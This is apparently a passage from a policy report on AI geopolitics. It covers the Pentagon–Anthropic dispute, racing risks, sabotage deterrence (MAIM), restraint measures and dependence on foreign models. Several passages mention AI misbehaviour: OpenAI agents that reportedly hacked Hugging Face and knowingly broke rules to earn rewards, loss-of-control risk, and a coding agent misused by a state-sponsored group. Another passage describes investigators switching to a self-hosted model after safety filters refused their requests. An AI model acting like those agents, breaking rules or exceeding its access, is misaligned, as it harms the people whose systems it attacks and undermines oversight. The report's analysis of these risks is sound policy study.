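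The courts disagreed about the ban. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin called it "illegal and baseless", but the Pentagon did not have to lift it until a second court had also ruled. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

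Hegseth argued that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and a commander who relies on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can restrict its use. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the Pentagon's treatment of companies like Anthropic "a strategic gift to Beijing". That may overstate the damage, because the Pentagon signed agreements with other AI companies and did not have to use Chinese models. But a national lead that depends on one company's best model is worth less to a government that has banned that company.

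The episode also gives a rough idea of how long a large military organisation that already uses AI takes to switch models. The fast-tracked move was due to take about seven months from Hegseth's order. That is much shorter than the years in The Cipher Brief's argument, but about as long as the six-to-nine-month American lead that Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra described in July.

### Whether AI agents could speed up adoption

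All of Ding's historical technologies needed people to install them, but AI might not. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, can write the software that connects a new system to an old database, clean up the records, test the result and show employees how to use it. If agents do this well, a country will need fewer engineers to spread the technology, because each firm can rent the skills it lacks. That would be a serious problem for Ding's theory, in which a broad base of skilled people is what is scarce. It would also make the best model more valuable, since the country with the most capable agents could adopt AI fastest.

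However, agents speed up only part of the work. A hospital still has to settle who is liable if an AI system gives a patient the wrong dose. A ministry has to run a tender, answer complaints from losing bidders and wait for its budget. Soldiers have to use a system in exercises before they will trust it with their lives. A better model might shorten some of these steps by making fewer mistakes, but a more capable Claude would not have settled the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over permitted uses. It might have made the dispute worse, because both sides would have had more at stake.

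The time agents save depends on how much of the delay is technical. If half of a three-year adoption is technical work and agents do all of it instantly, the other half still takes 18 months, at least twice as long as the lead Chhabra described. A software company with few regulators and its data already in order might finish in weeks.

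## The view that racing for a lead makes states less secure

A state that tries to get far ahead in AI gives its rivals reason to speed up their own programmes, sabotage the leader's, or start a war while they still have a good chance of winning. Some researchers conclude that racing for a lead can make a state less secure even if it gets the lead.

### The three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that a country racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, risks losing the race, provoking a war, or losing control of AI altogether. They are worried about this race rather than ordinary commercial competition.

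They only briefly discuss the risk of losing, noting that at most one country can win and it might not be the United States. That is a weak argument against racing, because a country that holds back can lose too. The argument is stronger if American racing makes China go faster, which they think it might. In their view, China does not talk or behave in public as if it were racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's AI Plus programme, which sets targets for adoption, fits this reading, though public statements reveal little about any secret project.

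A race could lead to war in several ways. Military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state that is losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. Governments can't count AI systems the way they count missiles, so each side may believe it would win. A government may also fear that its rival's AI will find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this, but Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear could make a state quicker to fire.

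People who hold this view are less sure that any state would deliberately start a war to stop a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk.

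The risk of losing control comes from the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Training rewards a system's behavior without revealing the reasons for it, so a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn rewards. A race leaves less time and money for work on this problem, makes developers more secretive, and tempts them to loosen restraints before a competitor does. The least cautious developer could then cause a catastrophe for everyone, including the leading country.

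Nobody knows how likely that is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share what it learns about AI safety, because no state benefits if its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing doesn't require a treaty. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about a ban on superintelligence, partly because better algorithms may eventually let people build it on widely available hardware.

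### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon examined why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise how it will behave later.

Suppose a leader and its rival disagree over how to divide something valuable. The rival has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but only a 20% chance once the leader's AI has matured. Whenever they fight, the war does each side damage equal to 10% of the value of what they are dividing.

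| Outcome | Rival's share | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 50 − 10 = 40% | 50 − 10 = 40% |
| War after the leader's AI matures | 20 − 10 = 10% | 80 − 10 = 70% |
| Best later bargain for the rival | 30% | 70% |
| A promise the leader cannot break | 45% | 55% |

If the rival waits, the leader will be able to get 70% by fighting and won't accept less in a bargain, so the rival can expect 30% at most. Fighting now is worth 40% to the rival, so it prefers war.

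The leader and the rival would both do better if the leader promised the rival 45%. But the rival knows that the leader will have a strong reason to break that promise once its AI matures, so the rival attacks unless the leader can bind itself to the promise.

In general, the rival prefers war if the shift in power is greater than the two sides' combined war costs:

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c*₁ + *c*₂

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, *c*₁ is the rival's cost of war and *c*₂ is the leader's. In the example, the rival's chance of winning falls by 30 points and the costs add up to 20. If war cost each side 20%, the costs would add up to 40, which is more than the fall, and the rival would wait.

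The speed of the shift also affects the risk of an attack. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares gradual improvement in AI with abrupt jumps. If AI improves gradually, the weaker state has little reason to attack, because it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If a jump could quickly give the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker state has much more reason to strike first. The same 30-point shift spread evenly over six years would be only five points a year, and the two states could adjust their bargain as they went.

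### How states could misread each other

The example assumes that both sides know the odds, but real governments would not. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national-security figures, most of them American, and none was confident that they could predict how AI would affect security. Retired general Jack Shanahan described leaders who hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

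A government that knows little about its rival's AI may fear a threat that doesn't exist and attack, or may miss a real one. Knowing more can also be dangerous, because it may persuade a government that it can win. Pruet and colleagues think AI could make some secrets easier to uncover and others harder to detect. For example, a model might work out a rival's weapon design from public science, while discoveries it made in a small data centre would be almost impossible to see from outside.

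Pruet and colleagues illustrate the danger with submarines, which deter nuclear attack because they are so hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, while the United States was still putting its new Columbia-class submarines into service. The researchers do not predict this, and they say there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. But a government that waits for good measurements may find its submarines already vulnerable.

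Rivals may also mistake a company's achievement for a government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players. The military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with the power of the American state. Beijing could make the same connection with Anthropic's models, even while the Pentagon is trying to stop using them.

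### Sabotage as a deterrent

An all-out nuclear war would destroy nearly everything each side values, so a rival whose weapons are safe for now should prefer almost any peace. A limited attack on data centres looks much less damaging to the attacker. If the attacker thinks the attack has a 10% chance of escalating into a ruinous war, its expected loss is about 10% of what it has at stake, the same as in the example.

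*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on the threat of sabotage. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the paper forecasts that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival races to superintelligence, and will stop that rival with cyberattacks or strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. Expecting this gives each side a reason not to bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

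*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence through threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it, though critics doubt that either condition would be met.

Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors, as a line that no state should cross. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a rival might recognise such automation too late and that developers can approach it in small steps. Claude's share of Anthropic's research has grown, for example, and it is hard to say at what point a foreign government should have acted.

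Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to intervene. They also argue that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

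Sabotage might only delay a project. Abecassis points out that developers can restart training from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the few war games he had seen, China and the United States kept sabotaging each other's projects without stopping either. Hendrycks and Khoja think delay is still useful, because a state that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research. They add that the largest data centres are hard to put underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

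Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, raise a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to a threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose if the rival carried out the threat, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. The threat deters only if the rival might go on to do something worse.

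But going further is dangerous for the attacker too. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. They suggest that the United States could instead protect its data centres, hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation, although they call this risky as well. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also worked on the triple-risk paper, warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects are well protected against smaller attacks, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which could make large attacks more likely.

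These objections weaken MAIM more as a plan for keeping the peace than as a warning, because a frightened rival may try sabotage even if it can't stop a project.

### What a leader could do to be believed

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. This restraint, as they call it, is hard to demonstrate because penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The people in charge may also change, or want different things once they could dominate everyone else.

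| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private assurances | Regular talks give some evidence of intentions | Promises cost nothing to make |
| Public promises | Voters and other states could punish a breach | Voters may not care, and other states may be too weak to punish it |
| Spending money to show goodwill | The leader shows that it will pay for peace | An aggressive leader would pay too |
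| Giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action | A president could not easily attack alone | A law that covers only soldiers or long operations could miss a quick strike by AI weapons |
| Models that refuse to help attack other countries | The leader loses a tool it would need | Users can get round refusals, and rivals can't easily check for secret models |
| Keeping AI chips in another country | The host can seize or destroy them if the leader attacks | The leader may take them back by force |
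| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks | The leader cannot use them to start a war | Either side might fool the sensors, and the leader may have other weapons |
| Automatic shutdown of the leader's own key systems after a first strike | Attacking brings an immediate penalty | A false alarm could be disastrous |

Spending money on goodwill doesn't help, as the earlier numbers show. Once its AI has matured, the leader can get 70% of the stake by fighting or 55% by keeping its promise, so it gains at least 15 points by breaking its word. If it has already spent 5% on goodwill, it gets 65% or 50%, and the gain is the same. A penalty works only if it is imposed for breaking the promise and is larger than the gain.

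Patell and Guest therefore find escrow more promising. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet, but it would lose them if it attacked. They admit that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything so drastic today.

If a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it, Patell and Guest think a believable promise would need great political effort and technical breakthroughs. A rival with doubts needs less reassurance. Suppose the rival in the example thinks its chance of winning might stay at 50%, in which case a later bargain could give it up to 60%. If it expects the best terms available whether or not power shifts, it prefers war only if it thinks the shift is more than two-thirds likely. A combination of weak measures might keep its estimate below that.

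Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, saying that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by American promises about superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that this argument leaves out the possibility of building trust deliberately. They also reject the idea that restraint is a favour to adversaries, because a preventive war would do the United States great harm even if it won.

### The case for a wide margin

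Supporters of a lead can reply that it gives a developer time to work on safety. A developer that is 24 months ahead can spend six months making its AI safer and still be 18 months ahead. If it is only six months ahead, the same delay uses up its entire lead. Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could give up part of it to get safety right and still negotiate a safety agreement from strength, as Anthropic also hopes to do. In a close race, either side would risk falling behind if it slowed down, and neither would have much to bargain with.

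This is a serious reply to the third risk that Rendall and colleagues describe, because the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest when two competitors are level. A state can also widen its lead without hurrying, by using export controls on chips to slow its rival. A crash programme, by contrast, speeds up the leader's own development and leaves less time for safety.

Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner assumed too much. The leader would have to choose to use its lead to work on safety, and the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. China would also have to refrain from attacking first. And an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

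A wide lead also makes the commitment problem worse. In the example, preventing a lead that cut the rival's chance of winning from 50% to 45% would not be worth a war, but preventing one that cut it to 20% would be. A wide lead therefore gives the rival a reason to attack, even as it gives the leader time for safety work. It may also make a safety agreement harder to reach, because the rival has to worry that the leader will ignore the agreement later. How large a lead can safely be depends on how well the leader can commit to restraint.

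### What would favour each side

The case for a wide margin would look stronger if a leading state used part of its lead to improve safety, for instance by delaying a model it could have released. The US government has so far shown little sign of doing this. Rendall and colleagues count the Trump administration among those who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. Supporters of a lead could reply that the present margin is too small to test their argument. Their case would also look stronger if China became more willing to accept inspections or limits as it fell further behind.

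Evidence that American racing was making China race would support the view of Rendall and colleagues. For example, Beijing might start a secret state project to build superintelligence, or move scarce chips from everyday uses to a few enormous training runs, soon after a similar American decision. If developers dropped safety tests because a foreign competitor was close behind, that would support Rendall and colleagues' argument about control, but also the view that close races are the dangerous ones.

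The fear of preventive attack is harder to test, because states hide sabotage and may not act until a rival seems close to dominance. In April 2025, Abecassis was asking why states had not gone beyond export controls to stop each other's AI progress. The danger would look smaller if the American lead grew to well over a year and China neither threatened nor attacked American projects. It would look greater if Beijing announced that it would not tolerate AI beyond a certain level, or if investigators traced damage at a data centre to a foreign government.

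The danger of racing also depends on whether AI's military value grows steadily or in jumps. Pruet and colleagues describe a middle case, in which AI is extraordinarily good at a few things, such as cyber security, and ordinary at others. A rival could then have reason to fear a sudden loss of security in its computer networks long before anyone built superintelligence.

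## The view that dependence is the danger, whoever leads

Most countries will never lead in frontier AI, so they care less about who wins than about whether the winner will keep supplying them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore treat dependence itself as a national-security problem.

### Why a dependent state could lose twice

Models now help defenders find software flaws, sort alerts and investigate break-ins. If a producer state cuts off a customer country, that country's defenders lose this help, but its attackers may still have it. They can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards, or misuse a closed model through an ordinary account, as a Chinese state-sponsored group did with Anthropic's coding agent in 2025. The country could therefore lose the best defensive tools while facing attackers whose tools are nearly as good.

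The June 2026 order showed how fast customers can lose access to a model. Those who reached the two Anthropic models through large cloud companies lost them when everyone else did, because the order applied to the developer. A ministry that rents one model from three cloud companies therefore still has only one supplier. The damage went beyond security, because businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task.

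A producer can also restore access to some customers before others and ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of a partnership that includes a planned five-gigawatt AI campus.

This argument rests on a single episode, and foreign users regained access to Anthropic's more widely used model in under three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which a country can fix without a frontier model. American developers earn a growing share of their income abroad, so withdrawing a model hurts them too. But Washington still issued the order, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a tool once they know it works.

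### How a supplier's position becomes power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), explain how ordinary business can give a government this kind of power. A bank that wants to send payments abroad joins the messaging service most other banks already use, which makes the service more attractive to the next bank. Over time, nearly all the traffic comes to run through a few hubs. Companies build the hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it against other countries in two ways.

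Farrell and Newman use the term "chokepoint effect" for cutting others off and "panopticon effect" for watching others' traffic. The second term comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate.

To use its authority over a hub, a government needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. The United States and its allies could monitor SWIFT, the main service for messages between banks, and shut countries out of it. On the internet, the United States could collect huge amounts of information from American companies but had no legal means of making them cut a country off. The European Union had influence over SWIFT but no equivalent of the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, so it could act only when all its members agreed.

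Both effects apply to a model that runs in a foreign cloud. Suppose a ministry uses a closed American model to check its software for flaws. The US government can order the developer to refuse the ministry's requests. Export-control law has given the government the legal means to control models, which it lacked for the internet.

The ministry's requests also contain its source code, and the answers list flaws it has not yet repaired. Encrypting the connection hides this from outsiders but not from the company running the model, which normally has to process the text to answer. A government that could demand the company's records would learn where the ministry was weak. Farrell and Newman document this kind of surveillance through internet companies, not AI developers, but a list of unrepaired flaws would be more useful to a spy than most emails. The two effects also conflict, since a government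 that cuts off a customer can no longer read the customer's requests.

AI models are easier to leave than SWIFT in one respect. A bank cannot usefully leave SWIFT unless other banks leave too, but a ministry can change models on its own. It stays with an American developer mostly because there is no equally good substitute and switching takes work.

The United States is not the only country with this kind of power. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell summarises his and Newman's later argument that Washington must adjust to other countries having chokepoints too. China could restrict access to its developers' models as well as its critical minerals.

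### Whether coercion drives customers away

Farrell and Newman expect states that feel threatened to look for a way out, and to leave once the disadvantages of staying outweigh the benefits. Woodward and Rogoyski apply this to AI, writing that "coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it". The most persuasive of their three precedents is satellite navigation.

For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate than the military one. It also refused to share control of the system, mainly for military reasons. When the European Commission proposed a European system in *Galileo* (1999), it warned of "serious problems of both sovereignty and security" if others controlled the navigation systems on which European safety depended. It also feared future charges and wanted European firms to have a share of the market.

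The United States stopped degrading the GPS signal in May 2000, partly so that other countries would have less reason to build their own systems. Europe went ahead with Galileo anyway. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, sees no chance that Washington would have shut off GPS for Europe, yet French President Jacques Chirac had said that Europe would become an "American vassal" without Galileo. By 2003 American officials accepted that they could not stop Galileo and negotiated to make it compatible with GPS.

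So Europe, a US ally, built Galileo even though it had never lost access to GPS. But commercial hopes and the wish for independence also drove the project, and Lewis doubts that a larger European role in GPS would have been enough to prevent it. Europe kept using GPS alongside Galileo, which cost far more than planned. The Commission had estimated €2.2 billion to €2.9 billion, whereas ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* reports a total of US$11 billion. Operations began in 2016, eight years late according to EU auditors cited in Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder*.

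The comparison with AI fails because a language model that arrived 17 years late would be useless. Satellite navigation was already a proven technology in 1999, and a system that did the same job 17 years later was still worth having.

The encryption controls of the 1990s are a better example of lost business. The US government classified strong encryption as a munition until 1996 and limited the length of the keys in exported products. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. According to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, many American companies exported weaker versions of their products or stayed out of foreign markets, and by the mid-1990s experts projected billions of dollars in losses. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how industry and privacy groups lobbied Congress. The Clinton administration lifted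 most of the limits in January 2000.

Even so, the controls had an effect while they lasted. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* reports that manufacturers often made only the weaker product instead of one for Americans and another for foreigners, so customers at home got worse security too. AI is also much harder to copy than encryption. A good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but nobody can rebuild a closed frontier model without enormous computing power. People got around the encryption controls with software that anyone could copy, and the nearest equivalent today is an open-weight model.

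One feature of that period may return. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts that Washington will offer foreigners broad access to models below the frontier and choose who gets the best ones. Customers with access to a fairly good model have less reason to look for another supplier than customers who get nothing.

Cold War export controls provide the least evidence about whether restrictions drive customers away. Western governments used a body called COCOM to coordinate limits on the technology their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. The controls targeted adversaries, and allies helped decide what to restrict. Congress did worry about lost trade. In 1969 it recommended for the first time that officials consider whether a buyer could get the same goods elsewhere, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing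 the Information Society* (1996). But the June order restricted allies who had no say in it. It also stopped a service already in use, whereas a machine tool already in Moscow would have kept working after a ban.

The precedents support a weaker claim than Woodward and Rogoyski's. Allies who fear losing a technology will pay for a backup, but they may take many years to build it and keep using the original. The threat therefore harms the leading state more if others can quickly build a good enough model.

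### What it costs to keep up

Very few states could pay to train a frontier model. The cost of hardware and energy for the final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The standard cluster at the frontier has 100,000 AI chips, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion.

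However, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a state that waited two years could match today's best model with an eighth of the compute. But over the same two years, the cost of training a new frontier model would rise about sixfold at the growth rate since 2016, or twelvefold at the rate since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski think this growth may be slowing as power, capital and data run short, which would help the follower but not close the gap.

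*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. The figure comes from Epoch AI data on AI chip clusters in mid-2025, so it is well over a year old. Segal puts the shares at about 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

Public spending on AI outside the United States is small compared with private investment in American AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about $3.7 billion in European public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024. Private investors put 77 times as much into American AI in 2025 alone. Contracts and investments are not equivalent, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap of that size.

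### What governments mean by sovereign AI

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index*, first published in April 2026, tracks government-backed AI projects in countries other than the United States and China. To be included, a project must have material government support, an explicit national purpose, and real investment in computing infrastructure, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million to an infrastructure project or $250,000 to a model or data project. Infrastructure must be in the country or its region. The index excludes contracts that mainly buy ready-made AI services. It also excludes projects from before December 2022 unless they have had new AI investment since.

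The August update contains 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union. About 59% build infrastructure, 32% build models and 9% collect data. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed spending. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that 40% of the countries have only one project.

Most of this sovereign AI is partly American. In August, 63% of the projects had a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships included an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects with a disclosed base model, 14 use Llama, Meta's open-weight family. CNAS concludes that a country that builds a national data centre to avoid American cloud companies usually moves its dependence to another layer, such as chips.

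The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August. That could mean growing independence or just less disclosure. CNAS warns that its spending totals mix money already spent with plans that may never happen, and a count of projects gives a small language dataset the same weight as a supercomputer.

More states are training models from scratch, and such models now make up about 40% of model projects. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters. South Korea's A.X K1, from a group led by SK Telecom, has 519 billion, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion. The SK Telecom group trained A.X K1 on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, less than a sixtieth of the number in a frontier cluster. Small models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's Apertus to translate confidential documents,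 and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's models.

A country can gain sovereignty while losing power. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring sovereignty partly as the share of a nation's AI compute that it controls itself. A country that uses ten units of compute and controls two would score 20% on this measure. If its foreign suppliers cut it off, its score would rise to 100% even though it had lost four-fifths of its compute.

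### What a dependent state can do

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most states not to try to build the most advanced AI. They recommend several cheaper protections, each of which makes up for some of the others' weaknesses.

| Measure | Rough cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees of access to foreign models | Political concessions | The producer's government may break its promise |
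| Running models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The chips usually come from American companies |
| Keeping open-weight models as a fallback | A few million dollars to adapt each model, plus machines to run it | They trail the best closed models, and new releases may stop |
| Sharing computing capacity with other countries | Billions of dollars for a large cluster | Partners must agree on who pays and who may use it |
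| Training people and testing models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Skilled people can emigrate |
| Basic cyber defence | Varies with the state of existing systems | It does not replace a lost model's other uses |

A useful guarantee would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and some remedy if the supply stops. The American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department opened in April 2026, could include such terms. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes how groups of US companies compete in the program for federal support to sell chips, cloud services and models abroad as a package. But when the department lifted the June controls, it kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

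A guarantee, like a leader's promise not to attack, is only as strong as the penalty for breaking it. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking tools, and Taiwan could threaten to withhold chips. Most countries can't make such a threat, so Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that they negotiate in groups.

Running models at home protects a state against both of Farrell and Newman's effects, because nobody abroad can read its requests or switch off the service. But this works only with a model the state is allowed to host itself, usually an open-weight one. The chips would usually still be American, but those already installed would keep working if the US stopped selling new ones, so the state would have years rather than days to respond.

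Sharing capacity lets small states afford larger machines, though not necessarily frontier ones. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and start four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Even five would have fewer chips in total than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre, which has about 550,000. Europe would import the chips and pay roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity. Galileo shows how late and expensive a shared European project can become.

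A country needs skilled people whichever models it uses, since someone has to test, adapt and run them. Many leave for countries with better computers and pay. Keeping them may be getting easier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

Basic cyber defence is probably the best value for a poor country. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on patching, passwords and monitoring almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model. That could change if frontier models start finding unknown flaws faster than anyone can repair them. Basic defence also does nothing to reduce the dependence of a company that has built its products on a foreign model.

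### Hugging Face and the open-weight fallback

In July 2026 Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder with frontier models from commercial suppliers. The log contained real attack commands, and the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

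Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describe the models that refused as American. They probably were, but Hugging Face does not name them or their country. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, took the case as proof that limits on American models only make the United States less competitive. Hugging Face, however, said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

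Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, as The Stack notes, and no government had cut it off, so the case is weak evidence about coercion between states. But it shows that a model anyone can download was good enough for an urgent security job. Running the model locally also kept the log, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company.

An open model such as Kimi K3 is a limited fallback. When British and American government testers ran it against a simulated company network, it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. That gap would matter to a defender trying to find the same weaknesses first. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, also recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so a government that has the model file but lacks the hardware could not fall back on it.

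China and the United States could both make open-weight models harder to get. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) discusses reports that China may restrict exports of its most advanced models. The US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). After reports in July 2026 that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defence of open models. The leading developers of closed models did not sign it.

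Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, to store an open-weight model on their own machines, and to practise switching to it. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

A stored model keeps working, but it falls further behind with every new release. American leverage would grow if American developers pulled further ahead of open-weight models. It would also grow if Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best work, even if American models did not improve.

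### What governments have funded

After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, but most of the known spending began before the order. India had 11 projects in the CNAS index by the end of June, more than any other country, including four infrastructure programmes it added in the first half of 2026. One Indian supercomputer has Emirati funding and American chips. India's government also supports Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages for use in health care and education.

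*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they don't have to depend on the United States or China. The UAE has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024 to get close to the American frontier, while India has concentrated on putting AI to use.

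Britain launched a £500 million investment programme for domestic AI firms in April 2026. Its £1.1 billion hardware plan, published in June, includes £750 million for a national supercomputer in 2030. A group of British companies planned a late-2026 release of an open-weight national model trained on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. A single frontier cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts.

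These programmes cannot show whether the June order drove customers away, because CNAS's latest figures stop at the end of June and governments usually take months to approve a project. A sharp rise in projects without American partners over the following year would be better evidence. However much Britain spends on domestic computing, it cannot guarantee access to American frontier models, which Woodward and Rogoyski regard as a problem for diplomats.

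## How far ahead the United States is

American models led Chinese ones throughout 2026, but published estimates of the lead ranged from a few weeks to nine months. The estimates are hard to compare because they come from different tests and are reported in months, points or percentages.

### Months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one figure called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from psychological and educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. This makes it possible to place students, or in this case AI models, on one scale even if they took different tests.

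The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that Epoch estimates two quantities for each benchmark. Its difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model's expected score is then:

σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

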